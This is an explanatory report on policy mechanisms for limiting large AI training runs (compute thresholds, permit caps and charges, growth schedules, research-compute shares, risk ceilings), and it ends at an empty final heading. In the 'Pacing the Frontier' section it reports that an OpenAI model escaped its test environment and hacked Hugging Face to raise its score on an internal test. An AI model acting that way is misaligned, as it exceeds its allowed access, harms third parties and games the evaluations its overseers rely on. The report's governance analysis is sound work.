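# Mechanisms for limiting large AI training runs: permits, auctions and approval thresholds

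## What it means to limit large training runs

A limit on large AI training runs restricts how many such runs developers may carry out in a given period, or how much computing power they may use for them in total. A training run is one continuous effort to produce or substantially improve an AI model by computation on data. Supporters of a limit want to slow the arrival of the most capable systems, or at least to require that each new one be judged safe enough before it goes ahead. No jurisdiction has such a limit today, though some attach duties to models above a certain size. Researchers and campaigners have proposed ways to limit runs since 2023, and in July 2026 more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means of doing so.

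### How to count a run

During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the numerical connections inside a model until the model predicts its training data well. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) name three technical ingredients of this process: data, algorithms and compute (computing power). Training uses more compute than any other stage of development. Compute is usually measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, and the size of a run is the total number of FLOP it takes. The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares that total to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's speed, in FLOP per second, corresponds to the car's speed.

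Sevilla, Heim and colleagues describe two ways to estimate the total. One starts from the model:

FLOP ≈ 2 × connections × 3 × training examples × passes through the data

Each connection costs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, whenever the model processes an example. The factor of three covers the extra work of calculating how to correct each connection afterwards, which takes about twice as long as the processing itself. The other method starts from the hardware:

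FLOP ≈ training time × number of chips × peak speed of a chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, gives 30–50% as typical for large runs.

Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025, shows how accurately outsiders can estimate training compute. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format common in training, so at typical utilisation those hours yield between 2.7 × 10^26 and 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's own figure is about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest of any run it lists. The difference is small given that runs vary by factors of ten, but it would matter to a developer close to a legal threshold. Both estimates rest largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch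 AI calls vague, so a regulator with access to the developer's records could estimate the compute more accurately.

Runs of this size are hard to overlook. By the same estimates, Grok 4 cost $490 million to train and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, about what 31 average wind turbines generate in a year. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy once they leak. Chips are physical objects, so a seller or a government can withhold them, and large numbers of them need big data centres with conspicuous power supplies. Few companies can make chips, and the most advanced ones depend on ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print circuits, and on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

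Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But the owners are often not the ones training the largest models. Epoch also estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's supply at that time, so a limit that covered only today's leading developers would leave out many chips.

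The number of runs a limit would have to cover could grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 and 80 as the low and high scenarios, and more than 200 by 2030. An agency could know 30 runs individually but would struggle to do so for 200. Runs that look large today also soon become ordinary. The compute used to train frontier language models, the most advanced of their time, has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, was exceptional at the time, but Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that by December 2025 a single data centre could complete more than 20 runs of that scale each month.

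### Why limit them

The economic argument for limits is that a developer collects much of the gain from a run but bears only some of the possible damage. The rest of the damage, which falls on other people, is the external harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that a run would earn its developer $2 billion and carries a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion. If the developer is worth $50 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $0.5 billion and it still expects to profit from the run. The external harm is the remaining $4.5 billion. Unless the run also brings other people at least $3 billion of benefits, the world would be better off without it.

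Rivalry adds to this. In a March 2026 essay, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examined the race using a hypothetical example. Two countries could each build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. If country A builds it and B does not, the chance of human extinction is 50%, and A leads the world if humanity survives. If B builds it first, the chance is 60%, and B leads. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10%, and the world order lies somewhere between the two.

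When B rushes, A does better to rush too, because coming first means both a lower risk and a better outcome for A. When B holds back, A's choice is less obvious, because rushing alone adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. The better choice depends on how much A values a world led by B. If A values extinction at 0, a world led by A at 1, a world led by B at *v*, and the shared outcome halfway between the last two, then rushing alone is worth 0.5 to A and mutual restraint is worth 0.9 × (1 + *v*)/2. Restraint is better for A whenever *v* is greater than one ninth.

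So A will rush regardless of what B does only if it finds B's victory almost as bad as extinction. If both countries feel that way, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each rushes, although both would prefer that neither did, and only an agreement with penalties can hold them back. If their views are milder, they are in a stag hunt, in which each will wait as long as it trusts the other to wait. Credible information about what the rival is doing may then be enough to prevent a race. Carlsmith warns that real players can be worse than either model suggests. A government or company that does not believe in the danger will race whatever the others do and see no point in an agreement, so a limit that relies on goodwill will not restrain it.

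### Why not

If safe superintelligence would cure diseases and lengthen lives, delaying it also harms the people who die before it arrives. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who considered only the interests of people alive now and concluded that a slowdown of a few years at most would serve them. Carlsmith accepts the structure of the argument and adds estimates. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and disasters unrelated to AI might carry a 0.1% annual risk of ending civilisation or permanently crippling it. Even if superintelligence abolished both dangers, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks that reduction would be easy to achieve for the first few years but doubtful over decades. On these figures, the case against delay is strongest when a limit cannot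 be lifted or requires near-certainty of safety before the next run.

The second drawback is losing ground to other countries, because a national limit binds only the developers within reach of national law. Carlsmith cites an estimate that algorithmic improvements halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and a rival with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith is particularly concerned about democracies giving up a lead to authoritarian states in this way. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, reply that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced algorithms to steal. The size of this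 effect depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying, and it shrinks as Chinese developers rely more on their own research.

A limit can also entrench the companies that are already ahead. Sastry and colleagues list the concentration of power among the main risks of governing compute. Carlsmith is not very worried about this within a single country, because the regulator need not build anything itself. The US aviation regulator, for example, certifies aircraft without making any, and the manufacturers go on competing. Between hostile states there is no such neutral body, and Carlsmith fears that one project or one government would end up in control. The aviation comparison addresses the worry about political power better than the worry about commercial advantage, because an aviation regulator does not ration the number of new aircraft designs. If a government allows only ten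 large runs a year, each run that an established company secures leaves one fewer for newcomers.

### Who may train, and who judges the risk

There are four main ways to decide which large training runs go ahead. A regulator can review each proposed run and approve or refuse it. A government can auction a fixed number of permits, each allowing one large run or a stated amount of compute. It can let permit holders sell their permits to other developers, so that the market determines who holds them. Or it can require several parties to vote and let a run start only if enough of them agree.

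Each of these mechanisms determines who gets to train and whose judgement of the risk counts. When a regulator approves runs one by one, it decides who trains using its own judgement of the risk, so a great deal depends on its competence and independence. An auction gives the right to train to the highest bidder, who may have the best use for the model or may just be the least troubled by harm to others. The only judgement of risk is made in setting the number of permits for sale. Trading lets permits change hands when circumstances change, but buyers still have no reason to care about other people's losses unless riskier runs cost more. A vote draws on several judgements of risk, but some voters may compete with the applicant or expect to share in the profits, and they will not be thinking only about safety.

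### From the pause letter to "Pacing the Frontier"

The idea became widely known in March 2023 through the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that has since gathered more than 31,000 signatures. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not quickly agree. It quoted OpenAI's statement that the most advanced developers might one day need to limit the growth of compute for new models. In *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute said it did not want to halt AI research in general. The leading laboratories continued training. The letter called for laboratories and outside experts to develop safety protocols, but did not specify who should decide on individual runs after the pause.

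Later that year Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI offered an answer in a plan for the UK's AI Safety Summit. Under the plan, set out in *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), governments would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, except for one international institution with a monopoly on advanced AI research. Developers of somewhat smaller models would need a regulator's consent, which they could get only by presenting positive evidence of safety. Miotti called this a global compute cap, although it limits the size of each run and not the number of runs. Above the limit, the same institution would train the models and judge their risk, an extreme case of the concentration that critics fear. The limit would also now be far below the compute used for frontier models, since Grok 4 took about 500 times as much.

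On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately delaying when developers reach a given level of AI capability. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, but did not call for an immediate slowdown. They wanted these tools because AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. That fear had become more concrete days earlier when, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, an OpenAI model escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, another AI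 company, to improve its score on an internal test.

The signatories made up about 10% of staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind, according to figures reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Their account of the race still carries some weight, because they work at companies competing in it. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, one of the signatories, named antitrust law as another obstacle, because it can stop competitors from agreeing to hold back. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that the statement played down the danger. Others dismissed it as a bid for profit. The signatories did not choose among mechanisms, but a week later Lifland and colleagues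 proposed several, and argued that the US government could already, with little preparation, require American companies to slow down.

Existing law stops well short of that. In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced the first compute threshold, a size in FLOP above which a rule applies, but President Trump revoked the order. The bills now before Congress have not become law. California's governor vetoed a state bill with a compute threshold in 2024 but signed a narrower one, SB 53, in 2025. SB 53 requires developers to publish safety information and report serious incidents above a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but it does not limit the number of runs. The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching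 that size, as WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains. A developer that meets its duties under the Act may train any number of such models.

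## Choosing what the limit counts

Developers will adapt to whatever a limit counts. A limit can apply to the size of each run, the number of runs above a certain size, the total compute of all large runs, the share of a company's compute that goes into research, or the yearly growth of the largest permitted run. The table gives an invented limit of each kind and the likely response of a developer with enough chips for 10^27 FLOP of training a year.

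| What the limit counts | Example | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Size of each run | No run above 10^26 FLOP | Carry out ten runs of 10^26 FLOP, or improve one model in stages and call each stage a new run |
| Number of runs | Two runs a year above 10^25 FLOP | Make both as large as possible, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP each |
| Total compute | 2 × 10^26 FLOP a year for all runs above 10^25 FLOP | Put the whole allowance into one run, and use the spare chips for runs just below 10^25 FLOP |
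| Share spent on research | 15% of the company's compute | Buy more chips, relabel research as something else, or pay another company to do it |
| Growth of the largest run | 58% a year | Train at the limit every year and look for further gains in better algorithms |

### The size of each run

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China ban all training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. They argue for such low thresholds because nobody knows at what size a run becomes dangerous, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B,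 which were close to the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, the highest Epoch AI estimate that Our World in Data has charted.

The draft would also forbid anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10^22. The chip rule therefore protects the ban well but leaves plenty of room for unapproved runs in the range the coalition wants to monitor.

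A developer barred from one large training run can try to reach the same result in smaller steps, by training an existing model further (fine-tuning) or by combining several models. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, an online proposal from 2023, counters both tactics with what it calls an effective training footprint. A fine-tuned model's footprint includes the compute used to train the original model, and a combined system's footprint is the sum of its models' footprints. The measure does not cover developers who use one model to write the training data for another. A stricter rule would add the first model's compute, but a developer who starts from a downloaded model may have no record of how much that was.

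### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

Even a limit that nobody evades loses force as algorithms improve. Researchers measure the improvement in effective compute. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* uses Epoch AI's definition, which is the increase in scale that would have produced the same performance without any innovation. If algorithms become *g* times as efficient each year, then after *t* years a limit of *C* FLOP allows what would at first have taken

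*C* × *g*^*t* FLOP

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after two years developers limited to 10^26 FLOP could achieve what would have taken 9 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. To keep the limit equally strict, a regulator would have to lower it to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP by then. At the same rate, the draft agreement's ban at 10^24 FLOP would allow a new model as good as DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into algorithms, and would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance.

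A rate of three is close to the historical rate. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the necessary compute halves every eight months, or falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. Progress in 2026 has probably been faster. In November OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Loss can fall because of larger runs as well as better algorithms, so the calculation does not give a new value for *g*.

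But larger runs seem unlikely to explain most of it. GPT-6 Astra took less than twice the compute of Grok 4, which came out 14 months earlier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP. He attributed much of the recent progress to algorithms, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The disclosure doesn't rule out that the strongest Claude models took more. Still, a regulator who assumes a rate of three is more likely to set the limit too high than too low. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, describes the disclosure as bad news for any agreement that monitors only large clusters of chips, because smaller clusters may soon be enough to train dangerous models.

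The erosion could become far worse once AI systems do AI research. Redwood Research has published one researcher's guess that effective compute would grow about a millionfold in the first year after AI research is fully automated. If that happened and the gains carried over to small runs, a single H100 could train a model as capable as GPT-6 Astra in about a month. A limit on the size of runs would then be almost useless, so it would have to achieve its purpose before that point.

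One way around the problem is to limit results instead of compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more compute. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss doesn't capture the effect of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of capability, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

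Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also objects that developers could make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Kaplan would therefore track loss together with the finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Those measurements reflect the danger more directly than FLOP, but they depend more on the judgement of whoever designs and interprets the tests.

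### The number of runs and their total compute

A cap on the number of training runs needs a minimum size for a run to count, and that size determines how much work the regulator will have. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models would exceed the compute thresholds used by the European Union (10^25 FLOP) and California (10^26 FLOP). They assumed that AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and divided the part used for training among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in 2017–2023.

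| Size of model | Count in April 2025 | Median forecast for end of 2028 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

Outsiders can check the forecast only roughly, because laboratories keep their training compute secret. About half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch AI's database have no compute figure, and Our World in Data notes that many of these are the newest leading models. Evidence from 2026 suggests that the forecast number of models above 10^26 FLOP is somewhat high. The compute used in the largest known run has grown more slowly than Kumar and Manning's assumptions imply, and most new Claude models fall below that threshold. But Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so other laboratories may well have more models above it.

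A threshold of 10^26 FLOP can also miss models that matter. McCandlish pointed out that it had left the Hugging Face hack outside the rules. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers, although it expects the change to affect its own models more than most. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected to the same threshold in a draft federal bill. He argued that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The median forecast of 165 models above that threshold by the end of 2028 lends his objection some support, especially against a cap, under which all those developers would compete for a few places.

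Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that rises with the largest training run to date. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of that run, it would capture a steady 14 to 16 models a year by their median forecast. Based on GPT-6 Astra, the threshold would currently be 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, almost the same as California's. The regulator's workload would stay manageable, but each record-breaking run would raise the threshold for everyone else, and models that counted as dangerous one year could be exempt the next.

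Wherever the line is drawn, if the number of runs is capped, a developer with a single place will use it for the largest run it can afford. If danger grows with size, the cap encourages the most dangerous runs. A cap on total compute removes that incentive, because a run twice as large uses twice as much of the allowance. It can also exempt small runs and still cover most training compute. Kumar and Manning estimate that in 2023, 90% of the compute used to train released models went to models within a factor of ten of the largest. Permits that each cover a stated amount of compute would implement such a cap. But an allowance meant for ten runs of 10^26 FLOP also permits one of 10^27, so a designer who fears the largest models needs to limit the size of each run as well.

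### The growth of the largest run

Some proposals would let the limit rise on a schedule, so that AI could go on improving at a slower pace. An OOM is an order of magnitude, a factor of ten, so the 0.2 OOMs/year target would let the largest run grow by a factor of 10^0.2, or 58%, each year. Starting from 10^24 FLOP in 2022, the formula is

largest permitted run = 10^(24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022)) FLOP

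This allows 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026 and does not allow 10^26 until 2032. OpenAI could not have released GPT-4 before March 2029, based on the proposal's estimate of its size, or GPT-6 Astra before late 2036.

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* sets a starting date in the past so that nobody can loosen the limit by prolonging negotiations. One commenter replied that developers without a model like GPT-4 would be unlikely to agree to stay behind OpenAI until 2029. Another worried about a compute overhang, a growing stock of chips that the limit keeps developers from using for larger runs. Anyone who then broke the limit could get far ahead, so this commenter wanted the limit to rise slightly faster than Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. The proposed limit does, doubling every 18 months. But developers have also been buying many more chips. If the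 compute used for AI grows 4.1-fold a year, as Kumar and Manning assumed, the ratio of available compute to the largest permitted run would still grow 2.6-fold a year.

A growth limit may achieve little when algorithms are improving quickly. If governments had let the largest run grow by 58% a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, the limit would have reached about 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, the largest known run, used only slightly more, so the limit would barely have constrained it, even though progress sped up during that period.

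The proposal does account for better algorithms. When a major innovation cuts the compute needed for a given result, the footprint of every model that uses it rises by the same factor. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year and the regulator corrected fully for this, the FLOP limit would have to fall by nearly half every year. Without the correction, effective compute would grow almost fivefold a year. Another commenter suggested limiting the yearly improvement on a basket of standard tests, much as economists use a basket of goods to measure inflation. In reply, someone proposed keeping the limit in FLOP and using the basket to adjust it. Developers might then neglect the tested skills and advance in others, so the regulator would have to keep adding tests.

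Raising the limit in yearly steps also affects when developers train. Most would start their largest runs on the day the limit rose, and the regulator would receive the finished models at about the same time. It could then test them side by side and postpone the next step if none proved safe. Raising the limit a little every day would avoid the rush but remove the pause between steps that allows for this testing.

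### The share of compute spent on research

All these limits apply to training runs, but developers also use compute for experiments that improve their algorithms, and increasingly for AI agents that carry out the research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a single limit covering all of these uses. From January 2027, a company could use at most 15% of its compute for capabilities research, which includes training more capable models, generating data for them, experimenting with algorithms and running AI systems to support that work. The rest could go to serving customers or to safety research. Companies would report how they divide their compute, and independent auditors would check the reports.

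In Larsen and Dean's illustrative example, a company without such a limit devotes about 66% of its compute to capabilities research. Cutting that share to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.4. They estimate that this would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors at an accelerating rate, by about a year. A rough calculation gives a similar figure, because if the company's total compute grows 4.1-fold a year, 15% of it will equal the original research compute after a little over a year. A fixed share lowers research compute once and then lets it grow as before. Larsen and Dean expect a year to be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use it to negotiate something more durable.

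The cap is easier for a company to accept than a ban on large runs, because the company can earn money with the compute it moves to customers. The cap also slows the algorithmic progress that weakens the other limits. But it favours large companies. One with ten times a rival's compute could do more research with its 15% than the rival could with everything it has, and a young company without customers would have to leave most of its chips idle or rent them out. The boundary of capabilities research is also hard to define, as Larsen and Dean admit, and a company under pressure will describe as much of its work as possible as safety research or customer service.

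State senator Josh Becker introduced a bill of this kind, SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, in California's legislature on 7 December 2026. From April 2027 it would limit the percentage of compute that very large developers may use for frontier research, and impose a deployment lag. For a set period after the last change to a model, the developer could not use it to automate frontier research, but could still train and test it, offer it to customers and use it for safety and security. The bill does not specify the percentage or the length of the lag. It covers developers that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the previous 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The spending test answers part of Sacks's objection, since few startups spend that much. From July 2027 the state's Office of Emergency Services could also limit the rate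 of progress in other ways, or require a minimum amount of compute for safety.

In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill and think it might, on an optimistic view, gain a year or so. They write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has advised one of the bill's co-sponsors. Their main criticism is that the lag does not cover models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP, an exemption they would remove or revise. A developer could train a new model just below that threshold and use it for research at once. Lifland and colleagues think such a model could already beat the older, larger ones that a lag of several months would allow. If algorithms improve threefold a year, this would rarely be true, because six months of progress only makes a model as good as one trained with 1.7 times the compute. To match a six-month-old model of 10^26 FLOP, algorithms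 would have to improve tenfold in those six months. The objection therefore depends on how much progress has accelerated in 2026, but the exemption will become more useful to developers every year in any case.

They also fear that SB 27 may come too late, since they expect AI to surpass human AI researchers during 2027. The bill counts operations and lets each developer choose the counting method, so a company with several types of chip can assign its research to whichever chips make the reported share smallest. Research could also move to startups that can use a large developer's newest model without a lag. That research wouldn't count towards the developer's cap, and the developer could still end up with the results.

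Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB* that the bill has support within the industry it would restrain, including from some OpenAI employees, though one of them had doubts about limiting a fraction of compute. Congress could still block the bill. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, a bipartisan draft federal law would override state rules on AI model development for three years, but nobody has formally introduced it yet.

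## Setting how much training to allow

Whatever a limit counts, someone has to choose the number. One way is to start from the total risk that society will tolerate and work back. If every run has the same chance *p* of causing a catastrophe, and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs cause at least one is

risk = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At 1% per run, 10 runs carry a risk of 9.6% and 30 runs carry 26%. Thirty is about the number of models above 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI projected for the start of 2027. Solving for *n* gives the cap:

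*n* = ln(1 − risk) / ln(1 − *p*)

A society that tolerates a total risk of 5% can allow five training runs at 1% each, or 51 runs at 0.1% each. The cap is only as accurate as the estimate of *p*, the risk per run, which nobody can yet measure to within a factor of ten.

### When runs share their dangers

Developers use similar methods, so if one run turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the others probably are too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the usual way of controlling models has a hidden flaw. If it does, each run has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and if it doesn't, the runs are safe. A single run still carries a 1% risk, but now 10 runs carry 6.5% and 30 runs carry 9.6%. The total is lower than before because the runs are dangerous only if the method is flawed, though in that case 30 runs would almost certainly cause a catastrophe.

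When training runs share a flaw, a cap reduces risk less than it would if the runs were independent, and far less than finding the flaw would. Cutting 30 runs to 10 lowers the risk by 3 percentage points, compared with 16 for independent runs.

Each run also provides evidence about the risk of later runs. After 10 safe runs in this example, the chance that the method is flawed falls from 10% to 3.7%, and the risk of the eleventh run falls from 1% to 0.37%. A regulator could therefore release permits in batches and set the size of each batch based on the results of the previous one. But the evidence carries over only if the next models resemble the previous ones. Safe runs with less capable models, however many there are, would not reveal a flaw that appears only in more capable ones.

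### Fixing the number or fixing a charge

Instead of capping runs, a government could charge for each one and let developers decide how many to carry out. If it knew exactly what runs were worth to developers, it could reach the same number either way. In a 1974 article, "Prices vs. Quantities", the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which method does better when the government doesn't know. Bourany (2023), in *Price vs Quantity*, sets out the approximation behind the result, which treats marginal costs and benefits as straight lines near the planned quantity. The result is

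Δ = σ² × (B″ + C″) / (2 × C″²)

Here the quantity is the number of runs that developers give up.

- Δ is the expected advantage of a charge over a fixed number. If it is negative, the fixed number is better.
- σ² is the variance of the government's error about what giving up a run costs developers.
- C″ is the amount by which that cost rises with each further run they give up. It is positive, because they give up their least valuable runs first.
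- B″ is the change in the benefit of giving up a run as they give up more. It is negative if each extra run does more harm than the one before, and its size shows how steeply harm rises.

Suppose, with invented figures, that σ is $1 billion, C″ is $0.1 billion and B″ is −$0.3 billion. If runs turn out to be worth $1 billion more than the government thought, a charge allows 10 more runs than planned, and harm rises steeply with each one. Δ is −$10 billion, so a cap is much better. If C″ is instead $0.3 billion and B″ is −$0.1 billion, a charge is better by about $1.1 billion, because a cap would block runs whose value far exceeds their harm.

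If every run carries the same independent 1% risk, each adds about as much expected harm as the last, so B″ is close to zero, which favours a charge. The argument for a cap is that later runs may be more dangerous than earlier ones, either because they produce more capable models or because they follow so quickly that nobody has time to study one model before developers build the next.

Several of Weitzman's assumptions are doubtful here. His formula uses straight lines, which poorly describe a catastrophe that might begin abruptly at some level of capability. It also assumes that errors about cost and errors about harm are unrelated, but a discovery that makes models more useful may also make them more dangerous. A charge would then permit extra runs just when they do most harm, which favours a cap. A charge also works only on developers who weigh it against their profits, because a company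 or government determined to be first whatever the charge would pay it and carry on.

Price floors and ceilings are a compromise between fixing the price of permits and fixing their number. Weitzman later described pure prices and pure quantities as special cases of a more general payment schedule. A government could offer 20 permits, refuse to sell any for less than $1 billion, and sell extra ones at $5 billion. Developers would carry out fewer than 20 runs if demand were weak, and more than 20 if it were very strong. The floor can only reduce the number of runs, but the ceiling relaxes the cap when developers are keenest to train. A designer who expects harm to rise steeply with the number of runs should therefore limit the extra permits to a few, or offer none.

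### A ceiling on monthly risk

A government could also limit the risk directly. Lifland and colleagues suggest that independent assessors estimate each company's risk, and that the government require it to stay below a limit, for example a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month. This would give companies a reason to choose safer algorithms even if those were less efficient. Even so, three companies at that limit for a year would together carry a risk of about 30%. Lifland and colleagues consider this the best regime if governments run it well, but warn that risk assessment is subjective and so more open to incompetence and abuse.

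*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines whether a government could guarantee a limit on risk while also guaranteeing that no advance would arrive more than a year late, so that a rival could not overtake. The model covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of humans permanently losing control. Both figures are judgements by Lifland's group. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5–10% for the risk.

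A company in the model divides its compute among customers, safety research and capability research. The hazard, the monthly rate at which catastrophe strikes if it has not done so already, is

hazard = (danger of the current model + danger per step of progress × speed) × e^(−*S*)

*S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard. Slower progress doesn't make the steps less dangerous, and it exposes people to each AI model for longer. Delay therefore reduces risk mainly by giving safety research more time. In the baseline, a month of safety research using 5% of compute cuts all later hazard by 8.3%. Gan derived that figure from a judgement that a safety regime would cut the overall risk to 40%. The regime is modelled as a one-year pause at the start.

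Gan compared six rules. Five were set to use the full year of delay, and the sixth, the safety floor, causes no delay. The table shows the risk of catastrophe under each rule, compared with 75% at full speed.

| Rule | Baseline | Safety research a quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors: minimum shares for customers and safety research | 16.4% | 59.7% |
| Pause that moves capability compute to safety research | 20.2% | 54.2% |
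| Safety floor: more safety compute, taken from customers | 45.9% | 67.6% |
| Pause that gives all compute to customers | 62.7% | 68.6% |
| Ceiling on monthly hazard | 64.5% | 99.5% |
| Lag: researchers may use only older models | 68.2% | 87.1% |

The ceiling does badly because the company reaches it only after about 13 months, and so slows down when it already has dangerous models. Under the rules at the top of the table, the company builds up safety knowledge early, when waiting does little harm and most of the danger lies ahead. The ceiling's poor result is partly due to how Gan models compliance, since a company could also meet the ceiling by doing more safety research from the start. The last column also depends on a choice to keep the full-speed risk at 75% however unproductive safety research is.

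A government can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough. The baseline ceiling is about 4.9% a month for three companies together, and without safety knowledge the final model's hazard would be 57 times as high. To comply, the company must halve the hazard nearly six times. If it puts all its compute into safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, or 17.2 months in total. The deadline allows 30 months, so no rule can keep both promises if safety research is less than 57% as productive as in the baseline.

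Gan's own policy works if productivity is at least 69% of the baseline. The company spends a year on safety research alone, then repeats the original 18 months of development. Compute has quadrupled by then, so development needs an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. At 69% productivity, the remaining risk is 8%, but customers get no service for 30 months. The policy also assumes that what researchers learn from early models protects people from later ones. If half of that knowledge becomes obsolete, productivity must be slightly above the baseline.

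Even if the risk stays under the ceiling every month, the guarantee about total risk is weak. At 4.9% a month for 30 months, the total could reach 77%, more than at full speed. A designer who starts from a tolerable total risk should therefore set a budget for the whole period, as in the calculation for a number of runs. Gan also assumes that companies comply, that assessors can measure the hazard and that compute grows at the same rate whatever the rules.

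### Who gives up the compute

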